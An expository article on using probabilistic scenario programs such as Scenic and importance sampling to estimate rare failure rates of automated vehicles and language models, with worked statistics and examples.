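# Probabilistic scenario languages and rare-event estimation of AI failure rates

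## Failure rates as probabilities, and why rare ones are costly to measure

A probabilistic scenario language, such as Scenic, is a programming language for describing test situations that vary at random. A tester writes a short program whose random choices and constraints define a probability distribution over situations, for example over the positions and speeds of cars at a junction. Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that estimates small probabilities from a limited number of trials. Engineers use both to test automated vehicles, and researchers have begun to apply the statistical methods to language models. Both groups want to know how often the system will fail in use.

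To make that question definite, a tester has to specify a target distribution and a failure event. The target distribution, p, describes the situations the system will meet and how likely each is. The failure event, F, is the set of test runs that count as failures under a fixed criterion. The failure rate is then μ = P(F), the probability that a run drawn from p falls in F.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, for example, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a highway-driving system in a simulator. Their p covered the starting positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles and the behaviour of the other drivers, which they modelled on US Department of Transportation recordings of real traffic. They scored each rollout, or complete simulated run, by its smallest time to collision, which is roughly the number of seconds until impact if nobody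 changes course. F consisted of the rollouts that scored below a chosen threshold.

For a chatbot, a run is a user's message together with the model's reply, so p has two sources of chance, which message arrives and which reply comes back. The reply varies because a language model normally picks its words at random, so the same message can produce a different reply each time. F might be the set of replies that a judge, here a second model trained for the purpose, rates as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 or more as a failure. They also held the message fixed, so their p ranged over replies alone. The same chatbot has one failure rate over all its traffic and a different one over requests for help with a crime, so a failure rate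 has no definite meaning unless its p and F are specified.

O'Kelly and colleagues argue for estimating an automated car's probability of failure rather than trying to prove that it never fails, because nobody can define "never fails" precisely enough for driving. Other drivers can cause a crash whatever the automated car does. And if the car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, whether it drove correctly depends on who was near the junction and on who is asked.

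### Finding, bounding and estimating

One bad run is enough to show that a system can fail, and testers can search for one without regard to p, using any trick that makes failure more likely. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out the limits of this approach for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. Automated attack tools test whether a model can be jailbroken, but they don't measure how likely a jailbreak is across a realistic population of users. If a tool breaks a model on 40 of 100 attempts, that rate applies to the tool's own prompts, and real users might type something similar once in a thousand messages or once in a billion.

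Bounding the failure rate μ means showing, for example, that it is at most one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, which may be enough for a release decision. Estimating μ means finding its value to a known accuracy, which is necessary for forecasting the number of incidents or telling whether a new version is better than the old one.

Some results that look like estimates of a failure rate show only that failures can be found. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to five safety-trained models. When they took one reply per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-reply test had therefore missed most of the requests on which these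 models can fail, as well as a difference between the two models. But 74.0% is not a failure rate either, because a request counts the same whether one of its 10,000 replies was harmful or 9,000 were.

### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw N independent runs from p and take the fraction that fail. This is plain Monte Carlo:

μ̂ = (number of failures) / N

Bias and variance describe how accurate such an estimate would be over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard error. Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased because each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, which averages to μ. The variance of a single outcome is μ(1−μ), and averaging N independent outcomes divides it by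 N, so the standard error is √(μ(1−μ)/N).

For small μ the standard error on its own is a poor guide. If the true rate is 0.00001, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00001, and it is also useless. The sensible measure is the relative error, the standard error divided by μ:

√(μ(1−μ)/N) / μ = √((1−μ)/(Nμ))

When μ is small, 1−μ is nearly 1 and the expression is close to 1/√(Nμ). Since Nμ is the expected number of failures, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up, and a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred of them. At μ = 10⁻⁵ the tester needs

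N = (1 − 0.00001) / (0.00001 × 0.1²) ≈ 10,000,000 runs.

Wang and colleagues arrive at the same figure of ten million, which they call prohibitive for a single image classifier and entirely infeasible for multi-turn conversations with a language model.

If the true failure rate μ is 10⁻⁵, a smaller test of 10,000 runs produces no failures about nine times in ten, so the estimate is zero. The rest of the time, the estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but no single test of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate.

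Simulation shortens testing, but only by a fixed factor. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. If a rollout covers one minute of driving, ten million rollouts amount to 19 years on the road, and a hundred processors at that speed would finish them in a little over two days. But the number of rollouts needed grows as 1/μ, so a failure a hundred times rarer would occupy the same machines for most of a year, and a new version of the driving software would need its own runs.

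Failure rates this low matter because the systems run so often. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. At a million queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about once a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. At a billion queries a day, it happens about a thousand times. To measure that rate to within 10% by plain sampling, a tester would need a hundred million runs, which is more than three months of traffic at a million queries a day, and a reliable judge would have to read every reply.

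### What a clean test record shows

Tests often produce no failures. If the failure rate is μ, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1−μ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives the largest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean runs support the claim, at 95% confidence, that μ is below 0.3%. Showing that μ is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million clean runs.

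With a few failures the usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down. Three failures in 10,000 runs would give a range from −0.4 to 6.4 per 10,000, and a rate cannot be negative. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by working from the exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which three failures or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For three failures in 10,000 the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, so the top is some fourteen times the bottom. In return for that width, the method captures the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions whatever the true rate is. (With no failures its upper end is about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives a smaller figure because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

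Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and drawn from p. A thousand small rewordings of one prompt provide much less information about the failure rate than a thousand prompts from separate users.

### How many miles would it take?

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of human drivers in the United States: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, they imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

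| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The vehicle's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
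| Rate lower than the human one, if it is in truth 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million to get about 275 million. The second row is based on the number of deaths needed for an interval of plus or minus 20% at 95% confidence, which is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. Estimating the rate this precisely therefore takes about 32 times as much data as bounding it, and the ratio is the same for any rare failure.

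The 275-million-mile test is also harder to pass than it looks, because it allows no deaths. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without one. Kalra and Paddock therefore present the figure as a lower bound, and they conclude that developers cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries by test-driving alone.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a vehicle without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. That seems right, but as the post concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe driving depends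 heavily on how much confidence was justified before it.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has covered almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own comparison with human drivers in the same areas, it had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The published figures imply about three such crashes, where the human rate would have given about 58. An exact 95% interval around three crashes leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of fourteen, as with the three failures above, but the whole interval lies far below the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock needed billions of miles in the third row because they assumed an improvement of 20%, and a much larger improvement can be detected in far fewer miles. Frequent failures are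 even easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three over 271 million miles. The cars were also already carrying passengers by the time they drove these miles. Waymo describes the record as retrospective and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a given version of its software is ready for the road.

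Evidence about rare failures before release therefore has to come from something other than ordinary use. A tester can write p as a program and sample situations from it in simulation, but plain sampling from the program takes as many runs as sampling from the world. To need fewer runs, the tester would have to draw dangerous situations more often than p does and correct for the excess with importance weights. Can tests sampled and reweighted this way replace the ten million runs?

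## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over test scenarios

To define a distribution p over traffic scenarios, a tester has to describe where the cars are, which way they face and what they do next. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed the Scenic language to produce scenes that are realistic but still vary randomly. As they point out in *Scenic*, if a dozen cars were placed at random positions and angles, many would face sideways or occupy the same space.

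### A program for a sudden stop

The program below adapts an example from *Scenic*, a guide in the documentation of the driving simulator CARLA. In the scenario, a car ahead of the car under test brakes without warning.

```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

behavior BrakeSuddenly():
    strength = Range(0.5, 1)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(10) for 5 seconds
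    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

ego = new Car with behavior TestedDriver()
leadCar = new Car following roadDirection from ego for Range(10, 15),
    with behavior BrakeSuddenly()

require (distance to intersection) > 80
terminate after 15 seconds
```

The two `param` lines choose a map, and `model` loads a library that represents the map's roads and supplies classes such as `Car`. A class is a template with default values. By default, a `Car` is placed at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there, so `new Car` already involves a random choice. The library also sets defaults that don't appear in the program. Unless the tester sets the weather, it is drawn uniformly from CARLA's presets, regardless of the local climate. That default is part of p, so it affects any failure rate measured with the program.

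In Scenic, `ego` is the reference object, here the car under test. `TestedDriver` stands for a behaviour, defined elsewhere, that lets the driving software control the car.

The phrase beginning with `following` is a specifier, which sets one or more properties of an object. It places the lead car 10 to 15 metres further along the road, following any bends, and points it in the direction of the road. `Range` makes every distance in the interval equally likely. Positions refer to the centres of objects, so the gap between the bumpers is several metres shorter. Specifiers can depend on one another. For example, to put a car half a metre to the left of the kerb, Scenic needs the car's width, which depends on its model. Scenic determines the order of evaluation automatically and reports an error if two specifiers fix the same property or if the dependencies are circular.

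`BrakeSuddenly` is a behaviour, which is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions at each time step. It picks a braking strength between half and full, follows the lane for five seconds at a target speed of 10 metres per second, then brakes until the run ends.

The constraint in the `require` line keeps the ego car's starting point more than 80 metres from any intersection. Scenic also automatically requires objects to lie inside the workspace and not overlap. In the version Fremont and colleagues describe, every object must also be visible from the ego car unless the tester turns this requirement off.

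### What the simulator receives

Executing the program produces a scene and a policy. The scene lists the value of every property of every object, and global settings such as the weather. The policy is a function that takes the history of the run so far and returns the next actions of the scripted cars and pedestrians. At each time step (0.1 seconds by default in CARLA), Scenic sends those actions to the simulator, the simulator advances one step, and Scenic reads back the new positions and speeds.

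The simulator, not Scenic, computes the physics, such as whether a braking strength of 0.7 stops the lead car in eight metres or twelve. To connect a new simulator, a developer writes a small library of object types and a layer that translates Scenic's output. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a flight simulator for a Boeing aircraft navigation system, and a robot simulator in which a Mars rover crosses a field of debris.

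### From raw draws to the target distribution

Suppose first that the program had no constraints. Let x stand for all its random choices together. If the road has area A and CARLA has W weather presets, the raw density is

p̃(x) = (1/A) × (1/W) × (1/5) × (1/0.5)

for the ego car's position, the weather, the distance to the lead car and the braking strength, in that order. Other random defaults, such as the model of each car, would add further factors. The factors multiply because the program draws these values independently, but a variable holds a single draw however often the program uses it. With `x = Range(0, 1)` and `y = (x, x)`, the point y always lies on the diagonal of a square. For independent coordinates the tester has to write `resample(x)`.

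The constraints then remove some outcomes, and the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion until they again sum to one:

p(x) = p̃(x) · 1[R(x)] / Z

Here 1[R(x)] equals 1 if x satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise. Z is the normalising constant, the probability that an unconstrained draw satisfies them all. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with the constraint `require x > 0.5`. Half the draws satisfy it, so Z is 0.5 and the density between 0.5 and 1 doubles from 1 to 2.

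Constraints preserve the relative likelihood of any two situations that satisfy them, but they can still change the mix of situations in ways the tester didn't intend. For example, requiring at least 80 metres to the nearest intersection removes every short block in the town. If short blocks have narrower lanes, the remaining scenes will have wider lanes on average than the map does.

Scenic samples from p by rejection sampling. It draws a scene from p̃, checks the constraints, and starts again if any fails. The density of returning x on the k-th try is (1−Z)ᵏ⁻¹ · p̃(x) · 1[R(x)], because the first k−1 draws must fail and the next must be x and satisfy the constraints. Summing over all k gives p(x), so the method introduces no approximation. It takes 1/Z tries per scene on average, or five tries if a fifth of raw draws satisfy the constraints. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable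 scenario they tested took at most several hundred tries and produced a scene within a few seconds.

Since Z can be tiny or even zero, Scenic's `generate` function stops after 2,000 tries by default. If one raw draw in a thousand is acceptable, it returns no scene about 13.5% of the time. The limit doesn't bias the scenes it returns, because an accepted scene has the same distribution whichever try produced it.

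Using constraints to produce an unusual arrangement therefore takes many draws. The sudden-stop program avoids this by placing the lead car directly in front of the ego car. A program that instead placed the lead car at random over the whole map and then required it to be 10 to 15 metres ahead would reject nearly every draw. It would also define a slightly different distribution, since the lead car could then be anywhere across the width of the road.

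### Pruning

Before it starts sampling, Scenic removes regions in which every draw would fail. Outside behaviours, the language forbids `if` statements and loops that depend on random values, so the software can see in advance which quantities depend on which. Fremont and colleagues describe four ways to use this:

- **Containment.** If a car must lie entirely on the road and is two metres wide, its centre can't be within a metre of the edge. Scenic shrinks the region accordingly.
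- **Orientation.** If two cars must be within a given distance of each other and their headings must differ by a given angle, Scenic keeps only those stretches of road that have a suitably angled stretch nearby.
- **Size.** If a group of cars needs more width than a stretch of road has, Scenic keeps only the parts of that stretch close enough to another one for the group to spread across both.
- **Reachability.** A car that must enter an intersection within ten seconds, at no more than 15 metres per second, has to start within 150 metres of it.

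In some experiments, pruning cut the number of tries by a factor of three or more. It leaves p unchanged because it removes only draws that would have been rejected anyway.

Pruning makes Z harder to estimate, however. `generate` returns the number of tries along with the scene, but Scenic counts only the tries it makes after pruning. One over the average number of tries therefore estimates the acceptance rate after pruning, which can be higher than Z. If pruning has removed two thirds of the raw probability, for example, the acceptance rate is three times Z. A tester who needs Z must multiply the acceptance rate by the share of raw probability that pruning left, or sample without pruning.

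Some testers will need the probability density of a scene, because an importance weight is a ratio of two densities. Scenic's documented interface has no function that returns this density, so the tester has to work out the unnormalized density p̃ from the program and estimate the normalizing constant Z separately.

### Soft constraints

Sometimes a condition should hold in most scenes rather than all of them. Scenic's *Statements Reference* gives the example `require[0.75] ego in parking_lot`, which should put the ego car in the parking lot at least 75% of the time. Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.75 and otherwise ignores it. The resulting distribution depends on when Scenic makes this random choice, and the published semantics and the documentation differ on when that happens.

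An earlier paper by Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), also titled *Scenic*, gives a formal semantics in which the toss is one of the random choices within a run. If the toss enforces the condition and the car's position doesn't satisfy it, the run is discarded and the next run makes a new toss. According to *Scene Generation*, Scenic's documentation page on sampling, the software makes the toss before everything else. After a failed draw, it returns only to the step after the toss, so the same toss applies to every retry for a scene.

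Let c be the probability that the coin enforces the soft condition B. Let Z be the chance that a raw draw satisfies the hard constraints R, and Z_B the chance that it satisfies R and B together. One toss per scene gives

p(x) = c · p̃(x) · 1[R(x) and B(x)] / Z_B + (1−c) · p̃(x) · 1[R(x)] / Z

and a new toss at every retry gives

p(x) = p̃(x) · 1[R(x)] · (1 − c + c · 1[B(x)]) / ((1−c) · Z + c · Z_B)

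Suppose that 10% of the raw draws that satisfy the hard constraints put the car in the parking lot. With one toss per scene, the car is there in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 77.5% of scenes. With a new toss at each retry, it is there in only 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 31%. The second figure is lower because the sampler always accepts one of these draws when the condition is not enforced, but usually rejects it and tosses again when the condition is enforced.

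The 2019 paper and the later one both state that a soft constraint holds with probability at least c. If each retry uses a new toss, this is true only when the condition is already fairly common, with Z_B/Z at least c/(1+c), which is 43% in this example. The documented procedure guarantees this probability whenever the condition is possible, so a tester should use the first formula. In the parking-lot example, the second formula would give densities about 2.5 times too low for scenes in the lot and about three times too high for all others.

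### Chance during the simulation

Scenic samples any distribution inside a behaviour while the simulation runs, so the braking strength in the sudden-stop program isn't part of the scene. In an example from Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, a car brakes for pedestrians. Scenic draws the distance at which the car reacts once, at the start, but draws a new braking strength, 0.8 on average, at every time step on which the car brakes. The number of random choices therefore depends on how long the car brakes. Three seconds of braking at ten steps a second adds thirty.

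Before constraints, the density of a complete run is

p̃(run) = p̃(scene) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, including earlier random draws, aₜ is the set of actions the scripted agents take, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The program fixes the scene density and π, the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions. T describes the simulator together with the car under test, and Scenic has no access to its formula. If both are deterministic, each history and set of actions leads to one next state. If the simulator adds sensor noise, or its results vary with the timing of the computer, the same scene can end safely once and in a crash the next time. Scenic can store a simulation, replay it and raise an error if the replay diverges from the original, provided that the first run recorded the necessary data.

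Constraints can also apply over time. `require always` means that a condition must hold at every step, and `require eventually` means that it must hold at some step. Scenic discards any simulation that violates such a constraint, so each rejection wastes a simulation rather than a fraction of a second of sampling.

A more serious problem for measuring failure rates is that whether a run satisfies a temporal constraint can depend on the system under test. If the program requires the ego car to eventually enter an intersection, and a cautious car stops short in a tenth of its runs, Scenic rejects those runs but keeps the corresponding runs of a bolder car that enters. The two cars' failure rates are then measured over different distributions, even though the program is the same.

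Behaviours can cause the same problem less visibly, because they can include conditions that Scenic checks while they run. One version of the lane-following behaviour in the documentation requires the car to be on the road. If a scripted car swerves onto the shoulder to avoid an accident and then tries to resume lane-following, it violates this condition, and Scenic discards the simulation by default. These simulations are more likely than most to contain a failure. A tester can write the program to catch the error and steer the car back onto the road, but should count the discarded simulations either way.

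### Values from outside the program

A tester can also let VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, choose some of the values. If the program uses `VerifaiRange(10, 15)` instead of `Range(10, 15)`, VerifAI picks the distance before Scenic draws anything else. By default, Scenic uses VerifAI's Halton sampler, which spreads values evenly over the interval instead of drawing them independently. The average over many runs is still an average over a uniform distribution, but the standard errors and exact intervals for independent runs no longer apply. VerifAI can also use the results of earlier runs to move towards values that produce failures. The sampling distribution then changes during the search, so the frequency of failures gives little information about p.

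### Comparison with OpenSCENARIO

OpenSCENARIO, published by the automotive standards body ASAM, is the usual format for exchanging driving scenarios between companies and simulators. Its XML version describes a single scenario by specifying which cars take part, where they start, and what triggers each manoeuvre. The scenario contains no probabilities, but a separate file can assign ranges or distributions to its parameters. The newer version is a language in which the tester states constraints, for example that one car overtakes another on a road with at least two lanes. A tool then generates scenarios that satisfy these constraints.

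A set of constraints determines which scenarios are possible but not how likely each one is. Two tools could follow the same constraints, one generating mostly gentle overtaking and the other mostly near misses, and the same car would fail at different rates. This hardly matters for finding failures, but estimating a failure rate also requires probabilities, which a Scenic program includes.

### Training, testing and debugging

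Fremont and colleagues built Scenic to train, test and debug systems that rely on machine learning. Their main study concerned SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images and draws a box around each. They trained it on 5,000 screenshots from Grand Theft Auto V and found that it did poorly when one car partly hid another, with a precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) of 62.8%. They then wrote a six-line Scenic program that places one car partly behind another, and replaced 250 of the training images with images generated by the program. Precision on partly hidden cars rose to 68.9%, while precision on ordinary screenshots changed little, from 72.9% to 73.1%. These figures are averages over eight training runs, and precision on partly hidden cars varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

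For training, the program's distribution doesn't have to match real traffic. The hidden cars helped because they were more common in the new images than in the old ones. In testing, however, a mismatch with real traffic makes the results easy to misread. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues had a simple automated driver in CARLA turn right at an intersection while another car ran a red light. The other car's speed was uniform between 5 and 12 metres per second, and the ego car's light turned green when the two cars were between 10 and 30 metres apart. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the cars came within five metres of each other in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. Both figures are failure rates under a p in which every crossing car runs the light. Multiplying them by the frequency of red-light running would bring them closer to a rate for real roads, but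 the speeds and distances would still be the testers' guesses.

After that study, version 3 of Scenic (2023) replaced rectangular outlines with precise three-dimensional shapes, accounted for objects that block the view, and allowed constraints in a full temporal logic. More recent work builds on Scenic to describe a system's surroundings. One example is ScenicProver, a 2025 framework for verifying systems with learned components.

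Language models can now write Scenic programs. In *ScenicNL* (2024), Elmaaroufi and colleagues used them to turn California's public reports of automated-vehicle crashes into programs. A crash report leaves many details open, such as exact speeds and distances, and a program can represent these as random choices. Ordinary prompting did not work well with the models available then, partly because their training data contained so little Scenic code, so the researchers chained several models together and checked the results with Scenic's compiler. The compiler catches errors such as a misspelt specifier or a circular dependency, but it accepts both `Range(10, 15)` and `Range(5, 50)`, so a language model that chooses between them is choosing part of p.

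## Importance weights, and when the weighted estimate is unbiased

Once a program fixes p, a tester can sample from a second program that produces more failures. In the sudden-stop program, the lead car's braking strength is uniform between 0.5 and 1. If only the hardest braking is dangerous, the tester can narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1. This is a fifth of the original range, so these strengths come up five times as often as they do under p, and each failure should count as a fifth of a failure. If 2% of the new runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%.

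In general, let x stand for all the random choices in a run, and let q be the density of the proposal distribution, the one the tester samples from. The importance weight of a run is p(x)/q(x), which is 2/10 in the braking example. With N runs x₁, …, x_N drawn from q, the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ F] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where 1[xᵢ ∈ F] equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The average contribution of a single run is

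E_q[1[x ∈ F] · p(x)/q(x)] = ∫ q(x) · 1[x ∈ F] · p(x)/q(x) dx
= ∫ 1[x ∈ F] · p(x) dx = μ

and an average of N such contributions also has mean μ, so the estimate is unbiased. (For discrete choices such as the weather, a sum replaces the integral.) O'Kelly and colleagues use this estimator for driving. Angell and colleagues use it for language models, with x standing for the model's reply.

### Conditions on the proposal and the runs

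The proposal must be able to produce every failure that p can produce. When q cancels in the proof, the remaining integral covers only those x where q(x) is above zero. Failures outside that region drop out, and the average estimate is μ minus their probability under p. If the car under test sometimes crashes at a braking strength of 0.85, a proposal that samples strengths only from 0.9 to 1 never produces that crash, and no weight can correct for the omission. The error always makes the system look safer than it is. A proposal may ignore situations that never lead to a failure, but a tester seldom knows which those are. The statistician Art Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, therefore recommends the "safe harbour" of making q positive wherever p is.

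The tester must also be able to compute p(x)/q(x) for each run, though not p(x) or q(x) in full. The unknown factor for the simulator and the car under test is the same under both programs, so it cancels, as does the density of every random choice that the two programs make in the same way. In the braking example, only the densities of the braking strength remain, so the tester needs a record of the braking strength in each run.

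Both q and the number of runs must be fixed before the final sample begins, but earlier runs may guide the choice of q. If every q they could lead to covers the failures, the final estimate has mean μ given each one, so its overall mean is also μ. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this two-stage procedure, which is common in practice although the classical theory assumes a fixed proposal.

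Bias can enter when a tester decides how to use runs after seeing their results, such as by combining several rounds of sampling and giving more weight to those with a smaller estimated variance. Owen warns against this because the estimated variance is usually correlated with the estimate itself. A round that finds few failures looks precise and also gives a low rate. Weighting round k by √k avoids the problem because the weights don't depend on the results. If the variance stays constant from round to round, falls as 1/k, or falls at a rate in between, the √k rule gives a variance at most 9/8 of the best possible.

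Stopping early causes a similar error. Suppose a tester samples from p until the first failure, on run T, and reports a rate of 1/T. If the true rate is 1%, the average report is about 4.7%.

Finally, a run with given choices x must be equally likely to fail under both programs. The outcome may still be partly random, for instance because of sensor noise. The proof then holds with 1[x ∈ F] replaced by f(x), the probability that a run with choices x fails. If the tester runs the proposal's simulations on a busier computer, and the delays change how the driving software responds, f changes and the weights don't correct for it. A new version of the software or a different judge would have the same effect.

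### The ideal proposal

An unbiased estimate can still be useless, as plain sampling with too few runs shows, so the variance matters as well. For independent runs it is

Var(μ̂) = (1/N) · (∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx − μ²)

where the integral covers the failures. One proposal makes this zero:

q*(x) = p(x) · 1[x ∈ F] / μ

The distribution q* is the target distribution p restricted to failures. Every run drawn from it fails and has weight p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so a single run gives μ exactly.

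O'Kelly and colleagues call this scheme "de facto impossible" because the formula for q* contains the unknown μ. A tester could sample from q* by running the original program and keeping only the failures, but each failure would take 1/μ runs on average, and computing its weight would still require μ.

The ideal proposal is nevertheless useful as a standard. Dividing the variance by μ² and rearranging gives

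relative error = √(χ²(q* ‖ q) / N), where χ²(q* ‖ q) = ∫ q*(x)²/q(x) dx − 1

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far q is from the ideal and is zero when the two are equal. For plain sampling, q is p and χ² is (1−μ)/μ, which gives the relative error derived earlier. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) uses the same divergence to state two classical benchmarks. Bounded relative error requires χ² to stay below a fixed limit however rare the event becomes. Logarithmic efficiency, the weaker standard, allows χ² to grow, but only slowly compared with the rarity of the event.

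### A case with a known answer

Suppose braking strength, measured on a suitable scale, follows a standard normal distribution, and the car under test fails whenever the strength is above 4. The true failure rate, from normal tables, is μ ≈ 3.17×10⁻⁵, or about one run in 31,600.

Let the proposal be a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at 4. About half of its runs fail. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

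p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

A failure at exactly 4 has a weight of about 1/3,000, and one at 5 has a weight of about 1/163,000, because the proposal oversamples more extreme values more heavily.

For the variance, the tester needs the average of the squared weight over the failures. Averaging the squared weight under q is the same as averaging the weight itself under p, so

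∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx = ∫₄^∞ exp(8 − 4x) · φ(x) dx = e¹⁶ · (1 − Φ(8)) ≈ 5.53×10⁻⁹

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(8) is the probability of a value below 8. Dividing by μ² and subtracting 1 gives χ² ≈ 4.5. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 4.5/0.1², or about 450 runs. Plain sampling takes about 3.2 million, some 7,000 times as many.

The advantage grows as the failure becomes rarer. If failure meant a value above 6 (a probability of about one in a billion), a proposal centred at 6 would need about 690 runs, while plain sampling would need about 100 billion. The number of runs needed with this kind of proposal still rises slowly with the threshold, so it is logarithmically efficient but doesn't have bounded relative error.

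Another proposal, which Owen sets as an exercise, is much closer to the ideal. It starts at the threshold of 4 and falls off exponentially at a rate of 4. Its weights are nearly constant, and one run is enough for a relative error of about 10%. But to construct it, the tester must already know that the failures are exactly the values above 4, and would then not need to run any tests.

Producing more failures doesn't always make the estimate more precise. With a proposal centred at 8, almost every run fails, but reaching a relative error of 10% still takes about 1.1 million runs. Most real failures lie just above 4, where this proposal rarely samples. In a test of 450 runs, there is about a 54% chance that no sampled value falls below 5. When that happens, all 450 runs fail, but the estimated failure rate is on average less than 1% of the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because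 a few tests include a value near 4 and give estimates far above the true rate.

Real scenario programs have many random choices, and the weight is a product with one factor for each choice that the proposal changes. Owen illustrates the consequences with a software project of ten tasks, each with an exponentially distributed duration. The project lasts about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. When Owen made every task four times as long on average, a single run out of 10,000 accounted for 43% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², was 4.9, so the sample was equivalent to about five equally weighted runs. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date when every task takes its average time. With 200,000 runs, the estimated probability was 3.2×10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and the variance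 was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. Lengthening the other six tasks had done little to make projects late but had made the weights much more unequal.

### Constraints and unknown constants

So far the densities have been known exactly. In a scenario program, `require` leaves only the raw densities p̃ and q̃ known. For any scene that satisfies the constraints,

p(x)/q(x) = (p̃(x)/q̃(x)) · (Z_q/Z_p)

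where Z_p and Z_q are the normalising constants of the original program and the proposal. If the proposal changes only choices that have no bearing on the constraints, the constants are equal and cancel. Braking strength is an example in the sudden-stop program, where the constraint concerns the ego car's starting position.

Weather may affect whether a scene meets a program's requirements. Suppose the original program draws fog with probability 0.1 and the proposal draws it with probability 0.5. Both programs require the other car to be visible at the start, which is true of 80% of clear scenes and 20% of foggy ones. Failures occur in 1% of foggy scenes and never in clear ones.

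| | Original program | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw draws with fog | 10% | 50% |
| Raw draws that satisfy the constraint (Z) | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% |
| Accepted scenes with fog | 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7% | 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% |
| Accepted scenes that end in failure | 0.027% | 0.2% |

The true failure rate is 2.70×10⁻⁴. A tester who compares only the two fog probabilities gives each failure a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the estimate converges to 0.002 × 0.2 = 4.0×10⁻⁴, which is 48% too high. More runs don't correct this error, because the weight is missing the factor Z_q/Z_p = 0.50/0.74, or about 0.68.

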